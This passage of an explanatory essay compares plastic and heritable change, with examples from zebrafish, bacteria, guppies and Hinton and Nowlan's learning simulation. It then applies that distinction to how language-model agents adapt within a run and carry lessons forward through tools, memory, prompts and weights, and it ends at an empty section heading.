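Plasticity can fail even when the cue is perfectly reliable, because a body can adjust only so far. Zebrafish live in shallow tropical water that comes within a few degrees of the highest temperature they can tolerate, according to *Evolution of warming tolerance alters physiology and life history traits in zebrafish* (2025). This leaves them little margin in a heat wave, so both their ability to acclimate and their capacity to evolve matter.

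In *Low potential for evolutionary rescue from climate change in a tropical fish*, Morgan, Finnøen and colleagues (2020) selected zebrafish for heat tolerance over six generations. They heated the water by 0.3 °C a minute and recorded the temperature at which each fish lost its balance. They bred some lines from the most tolerant fish and others from the least tolerant. They also selected for high tolerance among fish that had first acclimated to warm water, to see whether the benefit of acclimation would evolve.

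Breeding for low heat tolerance worked better than breeding for high tolerance. In the lines bred for high tolerance, the heat limit rose by only 0.04 °C per generation, about a quarter of a degree over the experiment. Morgan and colleagues then acclimated the final generation to 24, 28 and 32 °C. The high-tolerance lines had a higher but flatter reaction norm, meaning that they tolerated more heat overall but gained less from warm water than other fish did. Their advantage was therefore smallest after warm acclimation, when fish most need it. A hard upper limit on tolerance could explain this, because fish bred to be closer to the limit would have less to gain from acclimation.

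The critical-rate formula assumes that a lineage keeps its full plastic response as it evolves, but the zebrafish kept only part of theirs.

Even with this slow gain, wild zebrafish might keep up with average warming. *The relevance and application of measures of thermal tolerance to fish ecology*, a 2026 review, gives forecasts of 0.025 to 0.35 °C per decade for the rise in average water temperature. If zebrafish breed once a year, a gain of 0.04 °C per generation comes to 0.4 °C per decade, slightly more than the highest forecast. But fish die from heat waves rather than from average temperatures, and heat waves are becoming more frequent and severe. Morgan told Norwegian SciTech News, in *Global warming is faster than evolution* (2020), that the fish probably evolved faster in the laboratory than they would in nature.

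Other fish have gained even less. The 2026 review reports that mosquitofish from a pond artificially heated for 60–90 generations had a heat limit only about half a degree higher than fish from an unheated pond. Medaka, a small Asian fish, showed no detectable difference after seven years at 30 °C instead of 20 °C. The Felbrigg water fleas changed far more in two years, so results for one species may be a poor guide to another.

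Acclimation raises heat limits only slightly in many cold-blooded animals. *Meta-analysis reveals weak but pervasive plasticity in insect thermal limits* (Weaving and colleagues, 2022) combined results for 102 insect species. An insect's heat limit rose by an average of 0.09 °C for each degree of increase in its usual temperature. At that rate, three degrees of warming would raise the limit by about 0.3 °C and leave the insect 2.7 °C closer to it. Cold limits moved somewhat more, by 0.15 °C per degree of cooling. Insects can still avoid some of the heat by moving into shade or changing when they are active, but these measurements do not include such behavior.

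### Responses that come too slowly

The slope of a reaction norm describes an organism's response once it has finished adjusting, but not how long the adjustment takes. *Divergence in rates of phenotypic plasticity among ectotherms* therefore separates the capacity for plasticity, meaning how far an organism can adjust, from its rate. Burton, Ratikainen and Einum (2022), in *Environmental change and the rate of phenotypic plasticity*, argue that biologists have neglected the rate. There is much theory about which slopes should evolve, but in the models they reviewed, the rate could not evolve.

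Two hypothetical animals enter a heat wave. One can raise its heat limit by 2 °C and achieves about 10% of the remaining increase each day. The other can raise its limit by only 1 °C but achieves about 40% of the remaining increase each day.

| Days into the heat wave | Slow animal, 2 °C capacity | Fast animal, 1 °C capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 °C | +0.4 °C |
| 3 | +0.5 °C | +0.8 °C |
| 7 | +1.0 °C | +1.0 °C |
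| 14 | +1.5 °C | +1.0 °C |

The fast animal is better protected for the first week, although its reaction norm is half as steep. If the heat wave lasts three days, the slow animal never uses most of its capacity to adjust. It may also still be adjusted to heat after cool weather returns, when the adjustment is only a disadvantage.

Real animals seem to face a similar trade-off. *High Capacity for Physiological Plasticity Occurs at a Slow Rate in Ectotherms* (2025) found that cold-blooded animals with a large capacity for adjustment tend to adjust slowly. Many experiments keep animals at a new temperature until they have fully acclimated, and so measure only capacity. For a species that needs weeks to acclimate, those experiments overstate how much plasticity protects it in a heat wave that lasts a few days.

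## Bacteria, guppies and simulated learners: whether heritable change follows

When plasticity keeps a population alive, heritable change may follow quickly, slowly or not at all. Survival gives useful mutations more time to appear and spread, but plasticity also weakens selection for them, as in the models of steady and sudden change. Experiments on bacteria and fish, and simulations of learning, show both effects.

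### Bacteria that wait out a drug

Ampicillin and many other antibiotics kill bacteria only while the cells are growing. In a population of genetically identical cells, a few are dormant at any moment and survive a dose that kills the rest, which microbiologists call persistence. If one in 10,000 cells is dormant when a million are treated, about 100 survive, start growing again and rebuild the population. Because the survivors were genetically identical to the cells that died, their descendants are just as vulnerable, and about one in 10,000 again survives the next dose.

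Persistence differs from the plasticity of water fleas or great tits because it needs no cue. Rapacka-Zdonczyk (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, classifies it as bet-hedging and contrasts it with cue-triggered responses, such as growing into long filaments after DNA damage. Both let cells survive without genetic change.

Microbiologists call it persistence when only some cells in a population survive a drug for longer, and tolerance when the whole population does because its cells grow slowly or start growing late. Resistance is the ability to grow at drug concentrations that would stop other cells.

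In *Antibiotic tolerance facilitates the evolution of resistance*, Levin-Reisman, Ronin and colleagues (2017) asked whether tolerance delays or speeds up resistance. They exposed 14 cultures of the gut bacterium *E. coli* to ampicillin every day and let the survivors regrow in fresh medium between doses. After three or four cycles, most cells took longer to start growing, and those that took longer than the 4.5 hours of treatment could survive it. Resistance appeared after 7 to 17 cycles, and 11 cultures eventually withstood at least seven times the original concentration.

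The tolerance in this experiment was itself caused by a mutation. The team sequenced the first resistant clone to take over in each of three cultures, one from each strain, and found both a tolerance mutation and a resistance mutation in all three. Samples from earlier cycles contained the same tolerance mutations without the resistance mutations, so resistance had arisen in cells that were already tolerant. When the team restored the original version of the tolerance gene, the delay disappeared but the resistance remained.

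Tolerance came first partly because it is easier to acquire. Changes at many places in several genes can delay growth, whereas mutations for strong ampicillin resistance are mostly confined to one short stretch of DNA. The resistance was also only partial, so the dose still killed many resistant cells. Suppose a new mutant has multiplied to n copies by the next dose, and each copy survives the dose with probability S. Then

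chance that the mutation survives = 1 − (1 − S)ⁿ

With 64 copies and a survival probability of 0.001, the chance is 6%. If the cells are also tolerant, and this raises their survival probability to 0.02, the chance is 73%. These values are invented, but tolerance did raise the original strain's survival more than tenfold. Using measured values, Levin-Reisman and colleagues calculated that without tolerance, resistance would have taken more than 100 cycles to become established. Tolerance matters less at lower doses, because a single mutation can be enough for full resistance.

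The experiment therefore shows that one heritable change can make another more likely. It also supports part of the argument about plasticity, because the tolerance mutations kept cells alive without letting them grow in the drug. The formula does not depend on why a cell survives, so a plastic delay with the same effect on survival should help a resistance mutation just as much. But the original strains already had the persistence normal for *E. coli*, and the team calculated that this was far too little for resistance to evolve within 17 cycles.

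In one strain, the mutation delayed growth in only some of the cells, so descendants inherited a higher chance of becoming persisters. That was enough for resistance to follow. This strain is closer to the case of interest because selection had increased a capacity for non-genetic survival, much as it steepens reaction norms in Lande's rapid phase.

The same order of events occurs outside the laboratory. Liu, Gefen and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of tolerance on the evolution of antibiotic resistance under drug combinations*, followed *Staphylococcus aureus* in patients during treatment and saw tolerance mutations emerge rapidly, and then resistance. Levin-Reisman and colleagues point out that hospitals routinely test samples for resistance but not for tolerance, so they could easily miss the first stage.

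### Guppies moved away from predators

In Trinidad, some guppies live in streams with pike cichlids, which eat them, and others live in streams without cichlids. For *Non-adaptive plasticity potentiates rapid adaptive evolution of gene expression in nature* (2015), Ghalambor, Hoke and colleagues moved guppies from a stream with cichlids into two cichlid-free streams, putting 38 pregnant females and 38 males in each. A year later, after three or four generations, they collected fish from the source and both new populations. They also collected fish from a cichlid-free stream that guppies had colonised naturally long before, to see which way evolution should go.

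To separate plastic from heritable differences, the team bred all four populations in the laboratory for two generations. They then split each family of newborns between two kinds of tank. One received water that had flowed past a cichlid eating two guppies a day, so the young fish grew up smelling signs of predation. The other had no cichlid. When the males were about four months old, the team measured gene expression in their brains, or how active each gene was, by counting RNA transcripts of 37,493 kinds.

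In both new populations, expression of 135 transcripts had diverged from the source in the same direction as in the old cichlid-free population. Shuffling the population labels typically produced only six such transcripts. When source fish grew up without the smell of cichlids, 120 of the 135 transcripts (89%) showed a plastic change in the opposite direction to the evolved one. The other 15 changed in the same direction, but the plastic change was negligible.

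Ghalambor and colleagues attribute this to differences in the strength of selection. A plastic response in the wrong direction takes a trait further from its optimum, so selection on the trait is stronger and it evolves faster, while a response in the right direction leaves little for selection to change. As Ghalambor told Science News, when the environment's effect is helpful, "you don't have to evolve." Plasticity also decreased in the new populations, most in the transcripts where it had been largest.

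A plastic response in the wrong direction can speed up evolution in this way, but it also lowers the population's growth rate. In the example of a sudden jump of 6 units, the population without plasticity starts with a growth rate of −0.213. If a plastic response moves it one unit the wrong way, selection on the average becomes about 17% stronger, but the growth rate falls to −0.340. The population then loses 29% of its members per generation instead of 19%. Ghalambor and colleagues recognise this danger and note that their guppies may have avoided much of it because life without cichlids is comparatively easy. Their experiment tests how plasticity affects the direction of evolution, but not whether it saves a population.

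The 89% is also a share of only the transcripts that evolved, not of all plastic responses. If plasticity had already brought a gene's expression to the new optimum, selection would not have favored further change, and the gene would not be among the 135. However, the team found the same pattern in a separate set of 565 transcripts that were clearly plastic in the source population.

### Two objections to the guppy result

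Van Gestel and Weissing (2018) point out in *Is plasticity caused by single genes?* that one hormone can change the activity of hundreds of genes. They simulated 500 genes controlled by a single hormone whose level rises when there are no predators. The only difference between ancestors and descendants was that the hormone rose slightly less in the descendants, yet 87% of the genes appeared to have evolved in the opposite direction to their plastic response. A chance difference in one hormone could therefore be mistaken for 120 separate pieces of evidence.

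Mallard, Jakšić and Schlötterer (2018), in *Contesting the evidence for non-adaptive plasticity*, raise a statistical problem. The plastic change and the evolved change both depend on the same measurement, the activity of a gene in source fish reared without cichlids. Suppose a gene's true activity is 10 in every population and every tank, but that one measurement is 12 by chance. The plastic change then appears to be +2 and the evolved change −2, although the gene's true activity is the same throughout. Because the analysis selects genes with large apparent evolution, it tends to select genes with errors like this one.

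Ghalambor and colleagues replied that a single hormone would make the 135 transcripts rise and fall together from fish to fish, but few did. They also reanalysed Mallard and colleagues' simulations and found that only 26 of the 400 combinations of settings reproduced every feature of the guppy data, including the rarity of genes that had evolved in opposite directions in the two streams. Chance is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole pattern, but the reanalysis does not show how much of the 89% is due to the shared measurement. The 26 in 400 is also not a probability, because it depends on which settings the simulations covered.

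### How often evolution reverses plastic changes

Wei-Chin Ho and Jianzhi Zhang asked in 2018 whether the guppies were typical. They reanalysed gene expression from six experiments on *E. coli*, yeast and the guppies, covering 44 cases of adaptation. They compared each gene's activity in the old environment, just after the environment changed, and after the population had evolved. Evolution reversed plastic changes more often than it reinforced them in 42 of the 44 cases.

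They also used a computer model of *E. coli*'s metabolism to predict how the rate of each chemical reaction changes when the bacterium's food switches from glucose to something else. Across 50 such switches, the model predicted that evolution would reverse the initial change in rate for an average of 30% of the reactions and reinforce it for only 1%.

Ho and Zhang propose that a sudden environmental change disrupts the whole cell. Growth slows, and hundreds of genes change their activity in response to the stress or the slower growth. As the population adapts, growth recovers and most of these genes return to roughly their old activity. Many of the reversals are therefore part of a general recovery and do not show that each plastic change was harmful. Ho and Zhang accept that the plastic changes may be an emergency response that organisms need to survive. They dispute the further idea that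 plasticity brings traits part of the way to their new optimum and genetic change then takes them the rest of the way.

A reversal can still leave plasticity having helped. Take a gene whose activity is 100 in the old environment.

| Just after the change | After evolution | Plastic change | Genetic change | Genetic change needed without plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 150 | +30 | +20 | +50 |
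| 160 | 140 | +60 | −20 | +40 |
| 160 | 110 | +60 | −50 | +10 |

The last two rows both count as reversals, but their effects differ. In the middle row, plasticity overshot a distant optimum and still halved the genetic change needed, while in the bottom row it made the genetic change needed five times as large. Ho and Zhang checked for this and found that changes like the one in the bottom row outnumbered helpful ones in 32 of the 44 cases. The evidence is weaker for traits that ended up clearly different from where they began, which are the ones biologists usually study. Among these traits, reversals still outnumbered reinforcements in 33 of the 44 experimental cases, but they were no more common than reinforcements in the metabolic model.

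The objection about shared measurements also applies here. Ho and Zhang later showed by simulation that shared measurements can create a false excess of reversals, and they devised a correction. Reversals remained more common in the 34 cases to which they could apply it. *Weak gene–gene interaction facilitates the evolution of gene expression plasticity* also reports mostly reversals, in rufous-capped babblers, small Asian birds whose lowland ancestors colonised high mountains.

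The results differ in other organisms. *Plasticity leaves a phenotypic signature during local adaptation* combines 34 studies in which botanists took plants from two habitats and grew each in the other's habitat. The transplanted plants generally changed towards the traits of the plants that had adapted to that habitat. They sometimes overshot those traits, as in the middle row above, which can make plasticity and evolution seem opposed. In *Additive and mostly adaptive plastic responses of gene expression to multiple stress*, Koch and Guillaume exposed flour beetles to heat and drought. They measured gene expression and reproductive success in the same individuals, so they could estimate directly which changes in expression selection favoured. Most of the plastic changes were in the favoured direction.

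Evolution does not always reduce plasticity. *The Evolution of Phenotypic Plasticity in Response to Temperature Stress* reports an excess of genes whose response to temperature had become stronger.

Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of traits. A plant's height or leaf shape depends on many genes, so it can change steadily in a useful direction while the activity of individual genes rises and falls. Previous exposure to an environment probably matters too. The University of Michigan's *Past is prologue* reports that Zhang and colleagues found, in chickens, that plastic changes play a larger part when organisms return to an ancestral environment than when they adapt to a new one. The plants in the transplant studies may have encountered habitats like each other's before, whereas the laboratory yeast may never have lived on the sugar it was given.

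*Plasticity, homeostasis, and evolution across timescales*, a follow-up to the guppy experiment, compares populations that have lived without cichlids for longer. In these populations, brain gene expression evolved in the same direction as the plastic response, the opposite of the 2015 result. Genes with the most harmful plastic responses may evolve first, while others evolve slowly in the direction of their plastic response.

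### Hinton and Nowlan's learners

In all these experiments the plastic response is more or less automatic. Learning is different because an individual can try many options and keep one that works. In 1896, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could steer evolution. Animals that learn to cope with new conditions survive, and over many generations selection may favour those born with some of the behaviour that others have to learn. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson named this the Baldwin effect in 1953, though he doubted it happened often.

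The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed in 1987 how learning could lead to heritable change. Each individual in their simulation had 20 genes, and each gene set one switch in a simple brain. Only one combination of switches was useful. If every switch is fixed at birth, there are about a million (2²⁰) possible combinations, and an individual with 19 correct switches does no better than one with none. Selection therefore has nothing to favour until an individual is born with the correct combination, and breeding with an ordinary partner would probably break that combination up.

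Hinton and Nowlan let genes leave a switch open. In the first generation of 1,000 individuals, half of the genes were open on average, a quarter were correct and a quarter were wrong. Each individual had 1,000 trials in its lifetime. In each one it set all its open switches at random, and it stopped if it hit on the right combination. If it had n trials left at that point, its fitness was

fitness = 1 + 19 × n / 1,000

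An individual that never succeeded had a fitness of 1. Offspring inherited their parents' genes but not what their parents had learned, so an open switch was open again in the next generation.

An individual with even one wrong gene could never succeed. For the rest, average fitness depended on how many switches they had to learn:

| Open switches (all others correct) | Average trials needed, with no time limit | Average fitness |
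|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 256 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 0 | none | 20 |

With learning, fitness rises gradually as more genes are correct, instead of jumping only when all of them are. An individual with ten correct genes and ten left open to learning has almost eight times the fitness of one that cannot succeed, and each further correct gene raises fitness further. Selection can favour partial solutions because they make the full solution quicker to learn.

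The initial gene frequencies are enough to start this process. About three of the first 1,000 individuals have no wrong variants, and in roughly two generations out of five at least one of them finds the answer. The successful individual's genes then spread. In Hinton and Nowlan's runs, the wrong variants soon disappeared and the correct ones became much more common.

Open switches were still common when the runs ended, however, and the table suggests why. Going from ten open switches to five more than doubles fitness, but going from five to none adds only 3%. Once everyone learns the answer quickly, being born with it gives little advantage. The simulation also had no mutation, so if chance removed the correct version of a gene from the population, it could not come back.

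Hinton and Nowlan's problem was unusually favourable to learning. Fitness was all or nothing, individuals could tell when they had succeeded, and the right combination never changed. The population could not die out, because each generation had 1,000 members however badly they did. The result shows that learning can guide genetic change without Lamarckian inheritance, but not that learning usually speeds up evolution or that it rescues populations.

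### When learning weakens selection

Most of the effect disappears with a small change to the simulation, in which individuals can test one switch at a time and find out at once whether it is right. Someone born with all 20 switches open would then need at most 20 of the 1,000 trials, leaving 980 and giving a fitness of 19.6. Someone born with the complete answer would have a fitness of 20, only about 2% higher. If individuals could correct wrong genes as easily, selection would barely favor any genotype over another.

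Selection can weaken in the same way on ordinary traits, where getting closer to the optimum always helps. Suppose a typical member of the population is again 6 units from the optimum, while another member's genes put it 5 units away, and learning lets every individual cover half of its remaining distance.

| Distance set by the genes | Growth rate without learning | Growth rate with learning | Gain from learning |
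|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.213 | +0.052 | 0.265 |
| 5 | −0.105 | +0.079 | 0.184 |
| Advantage of the better genotype | 0.108 | 0.027 | |

Learning helps both individuals, but helps the one with the worse genotype more. This reduces the advantage of better genes to a quarter of what it was, so evolution slows to about a quarter of its former speed. As in the earlier examples, the population is still better off overall.

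In 2007, Ingo Paenke, Bernhard Sendhoff and Tadeusz Kawecki worked out a general condition for whether plasticity speeds up or slows down evolution. Plasticity speeds it up if it makes the logarithm of fitness rise more steeply as a genotype gets closer to what selection favours, and slows it down if it makes the rise shallower. Learning therefore speeds up evolution when it multiplies the fitness of better genotypes by more than that of worse ones. Growth rate is already on a logarithmic scale, so the gains from learning in the table above can be compared directly. The gain is smaller for the better genotype, so learning slows evolution.

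In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, by contrast, the benefit of learning at first grows as individuals get closer to the solution. An individual with 15 open switches gains almost nothing from learning, while one with 10 gains a great deal, so learning speeds up evolution. Once the population is close to the solution, learning can slow evolution down. Without learning, an individual one switch short of the complete genotype has a fitness of 1, and the complete genotype has 20. With learning, an individual with one open switch has a fitness of 19.96, so the final step adds almost nothing.

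The condition also covers plasticity that involves no learning. Plastic responses in the wrong direction, like those of the guppies, steepen the slope if fitness falls faster the further a trait is from its optimum. If fitness flattens out far from the optimum, as in some of the models that Chevin and Bridle review, even a helpful response can speed up evolution, because it brings individuals back to where better genes make a difference to fitness. Whether plasticity slows genetic change therefore depends on both the plastic response and the shape of the fitness curve, which field biologists have seldom measured far from the conditions a population is used to.

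The condition compares populations with the same genetic variation and does not account for how long they last. A population that evolves at a quarter of the speed but survives ten times as long may end up with more genetic change. Rapacka-Zdonczyk writes that plasticity in bacteria can protect cells from selection and so slow genetic adaptation, but can also reveal differences between cells on which selection then acts. A plastic response that comes too late may also increase the supply of mutations. When oxidative stress hits suddenly, some bacteria switch on their defences only after a delay, and in the meantime they suffer more damage and mutate more.

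### Rate, variance and autocorrelation

The experiments also differ in how the environment changed. In *Plasticity's role in adaptive evolution depends on environmental change components*, Vinton, Gascoigne and colleagues (2022) argue that these differences can help explain the contradictory evidence. They distinguish the rate of change, its variance (how widely conditions fluctuate around the trend) and its temporal autocorrelation (the kind of predictability that Ashander and colleagues varied in their model). Each affects both how a population evolves and whether it survives.

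Simulations of slow rises and sudden jumps by Scheiner and colleagues showed that the rate of environmental change determines how much a population needs plasticity. Variance in the environment affects whether heritable change follows. If the correct combination in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation changed every few generations, genes that fixed the old combination would become wrong, and switches left open to learning would be an advantage.

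In the bacteria, the path from tolerance to resistance depended on the environment's autocorrelation, which was set by the timing of the doses. Each day, ampicillin was present for a few hours and then mostly gone, so a cell that stopped growing during the dose could grow again the same day, and its descendants had time to acquire resistance. Under a drug that stayed at full strength for weeks, a cell that survived only by not growing would leave no descendants until the drug was gone. Levin-Reisman and colleagues' conclusion therefore applies to this daily dosing.

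Most existing experiments cannot test the expectations of Vinton and colleagues because each changed the environment in only one way. The guppies, for instance, experienced a single lasting move. The guppy results also suggest that the three components are not enough. Short-term and long-term evolution took opposite directions in similar streams, so the time since the change must matter too, as must whether the first plastic response was beneficial.

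## Language-model agents: what ends with a run and what is inherited

Hinton and Nowlan's simulated learners passed on their genes but not what they had learned. What a language-model agent works out during a run, by contrast, may disappear when the run ends or reach every later copy, depending on where the agent or its operator stores it.

In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) group the parts of an agent that can change into the model, the context, the tools and the architecture (how the scaffold connects the other three). They call an agent self-evolving only if its changes persist, a distinction close to the one between plastic and heritable change. The table divides the agent into smaller parts. A new copy here means an agent that starts a new run from the stored files, without the text of the old run.

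| Part | Ends with the run? | Does a new copy receive it? | What changing it costs | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | Yes | No | Little each time, but every run pays again | Plastic |
| Memory files | No | Only if it has the files and reads them | Little to write, but later runs must find and read the notes | Heritable if copied |
| System prompt | No | Yes | Little to edit, but the edit affects every task | Heritable |
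| Saved tools | No | Yes, if it uses the same tool collection | Writing and testing a program once | Heritable |
| Scaffold code | No | Yes | Programming and testing, and a mistake can disable the agent | Heritable |
| Fine-tuned adapter | No | Yes, if the operator loads it | Training examples and a short training run | Heritable |
| Base weights | No | Yes | The most computing, and a risk of losing old abilities | Heritable |

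The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the scaffold places at the start of every run. Its text is in the context during the run, and the stored original remains after the run ends. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adjusts while leaving the base weights from the original training unchanged.

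In most doubtful cases, an operator can test whether a change is heritable by starting one fresh copy from the files as they were before the run and another from the files as they were afterwards, then giving both the same task. Neither copy has been exposed to the new conditions, so any consistent difference between them is heritable. This is a common-garden experiment, made easier because old versions of software can be stored unchanged. It needs many repetitions because a model's output varies by chance, and two copies that behave alike on one task may still differ on another.

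### A renamed data field

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Amazon and Duke University give an example in *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (2026). An agent reads the logs of an online service and reports, for each part of the service, the time within which 95% of requests finish. Then a software update renames a field in the logs, and the report fails.

Suppose the field was called "latency" and is now called "duration". The agent's stored script looks for "latency" and finds nothing, so the agent opens the log, sees that "duration" contains numbers of the usual size, and recalculates the report from those. The report is correct, but the solution exists only in the text of that run. The next day's copy starts with the old script, fails in the same way, and has to find the solution again.

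The agent could instead write a parser, a short program that extracts the response times under either name. It tests the parser on old and new logs whose correct results it knows, and saves the parser to the tool collection only if the results match. The next day's copy calls the parser and gets the report right on the first attempt, even though its context doesn't mention the name change.

In the fresh-copy test, a copy with the old script may also eventually deliver a correct report by repeating the reasoning. So the inherited difference shows in the first attempt, or in the number of steps each copy needs.

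The agent could also keep the fix by writing a note about the new name in a memory file, but a later copy would have to find the note and apply it correctly, which becomes less reliable as notes pile up. The operator could instead retrain the model, but that is expensive, and changing the weights for one field name might damage unrelated abilities. The position paper therefore favours tested tools for a problem like this. Its example illustrates the argument and is not an experiment.

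Saving a fix is worthwhile only if the problem recurs. If working out the new name costs 60 cents of computing per run, and the parser costs $3 to write and test and 2 cents per run to use, the parser is cheaper overall from the sixth run. If the field's name changes every few days, it may be better for the agent to keep working it out. Testing the parser on old logs also mattered, because a parser that read only the new name would fail on last month's records. The mutant water flea had a milder form of this problem, because it kept its extra degree of heat tolerance in cool water.

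Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents gain from experience across six kinds of task in *Continual Learning Bench*. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It may send up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of that budget it leaves unused. The team ran each system twice, once with its experience of earlier questions and once starting fresh on every question, and called the difference the gain. The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context, which achieved 25% of the possible improvement over its own fresh performance. The same model achieved 18% when it relied on a notepad that it updated itself. Both arrangements cost about $30, according to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard.

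This gain includes everything that experience contributes, wherever the system stores it. A third run, using a new copy that receives only the experienced agent's stored files, would separate the heritable part from the plastic part. If a fresh agent saves 20% of its query budget, the experienced agent saves 80%, and the new copy saves 60%, then 40 of the 60 percentage points gained are inherited and 20 end with the run.

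### How a model with fixed weights adapts

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates each token from all the text before it, so an example or an error message in the context changes what comes next. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) review how this can amount to learning. Researchers describe an outer loop, in which training adjusts the weights over a broad range of tasks, and an inner loop, in which the trained model uses the examples in its context to work out the current task. Training corresponds to the selection that shapes a reaction norm over generations.

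Several mechanisms help a model learn from its context. Attention heads are the parts of the model that use earlier text to calculate the next token. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If the context pairs "latency" with "duration" once, "duration" becomes more likely after the next "latency". Other heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as giving a word's opposite, and one comparison found that larger models depend mainly on these heads. In some experiments, small models also learned to fit a formula to the examples, much as a statistician would.

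A more abstract account treats the model as choosing among tasks it encountered in training. In simplified form, the formula in *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* (2026) adds up, over all the tasks the model knows,

probability of an answer = sum of (probability of the answer in that task × probability of that task, given the prompt)

Examples in the prompt shift the weight towards the tasks that fit them. A task that had no weight after training cannot gain any, however many examples the prompt has, and the model then answers as if it faced the most similar task that does have weight. On this account, the examples are a cue that selects a response the model already has. Rød and colleagues cite a finding that fits this well. When researchers replaced the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones, accuracy often fell only modestly, so the examples seem to have helped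 mainly by showing what kind of task it was.

### Outside the training tasks

If training shapes in-context adaptation the way selection shapes a reaction norm, that adaptation may fail in conditions that training did not cover. Early evidence came from small models that learned mathematical functions. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues found that such models could learn new tasks of the same kind only after training on enough different ones. Also in 2023, Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues found that such models did poorly on kinds of function missing from their training.

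Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured where this range ends. Each task was a hidden rule that multiplies each of ten input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The model saw up to 50 examples of inputs and answers and had to predict the next answer. The angle between two sets of weights measures how much the rules differ, and at 180° every weight has the opposite sign. The team trained twelve models, each on rules within a set angle of one central rule. These limits ranged from 15° to 180°, which includes every rule.

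Models trained on a range narrower than about 120° did well on new rules inside the range and worse outside it. Those trained on 120° or more did about equally well everywhere. In ten dimensions, about 94% of all rules lie within 120° of the central one, so these models had to generalize to at most the remaining 6%. But those were the rules least like the central one, and a range of 105°, which covers about 78% of the rules, was not enough to produce equal performance everywhere.

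The result also shows that choosing among known tasks can't fully explain what the models do. An ideal reasoner that only did this would always settle on a rule inside its training range. The broadly trained models beat it outside that range, so they had learned something closer to a general method. With few examples, the narrowly trained models were more accurate inside their range than a standard statistical fit, because training had already biased them toward the right sort of rule.

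Theory points to a similar trade-off. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) concludes that giving rare tasks more weight in training helps a model identify the right task after conditions shift, but harms generalisation when training data are limited. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the loss of performance grows at most in proportion to the distance between the training tasks and the new ones. This limit is high if the new tasks are very different.

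The models behind agents train on such varied text that nobody can draw its range as an angle. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts write documents containing knowledge the models were unlikely to have seen, such as the legal system of a fictional country. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the 1,899 tasks. With them, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The models did worst on tasks that required them to discover a law in experimental data or work through a simulation, solving 11.8% of these on average.

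These low scores mostly reflect near misses. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but passed only 23% of the tasks, because failing one requirement fails the whole task. When it missed exactly one, the missed requirement was usually a local rule, such as a prescribed format or warning label, rather than a fact. Zhong and colleagues then had the model list the rules it could find in the document, write a draft, check it against the list and repair it. Its pass rate rose to 28%. When told to look for rules, the model found 94% of those on which the graders' requirements depended.

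All of the models in that test date from 2025, and the range of in-context adaptation has widened rapidly since. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, runs a set of games called ARC-AGI-3 in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July 2026, GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November. Some smaller models are still far behind, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 2.82% in October.

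A model's weights stay fixed while it plays, so its adjustment to each game is plastic. The improvement from one model to the next is heritable because it came with new weights from the developer. Heritable change increased the capacity for plastic change, as with the steeper slopes in Lande's rapid phase.

An agent's range also depends on its scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, a version of GPT-6, scored at most 62.7% when the scaffold carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and up to 99.9% when it also preserved the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. At the low reasoning-effort setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The weights were the same, so a measured range describes a model together with its scaffold. A copy with the same weights but a poorer scaffold inherits a narrower range.

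### Long and changing contexts

In-context adaptation also depends on how much text the context already contains and whether that text still applies. Rød and colleagues tested this with small models that had learned two kinds of formula, linear and quadratic. They gave the models up to 20 examples of one kind, then switched to the other. The more linear examples came first, the worse the model's predictions for the quadratic formula. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, but each helped less than the one before. Like the animals that acclimate slowly to a heat wave, a model may be able to adjust fully and still do badly for a while after the change. The team never trained these models on such switches, and warns against applying the exact figures to large models.

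Large models have a similar difficulty. Halfway through the database questions, Asawa and colleagues renamed tables and reformatted columns, so some of what the agents had learned was no longer true. They report that systems often stuck to mistaken early conclusions even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. An agent that has read thousands of log lines with the old field name might keep looking for it, whereas a fresh copy would start with the new lines.

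A longer context can lower a model's accuracy even when nothing changes. Rød and colleagues describe an older experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model answered questions about short stories perfectly when given one story at a time, but with only about 75% accuracy when eight stories were in the context. Newer models can handle far more text but still make many mistakes on long discussions. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of understanding online discussion threads, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0% and GPT-5 58.3% with the full thread in the context. Prompting them to reason step by step raised these scores to 66.7% and 60.8%, so the context held information that the models had failed to use. The scores do not separate the effect of length from the difficulty of the questions.

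### The same lesson in the context or in the weights

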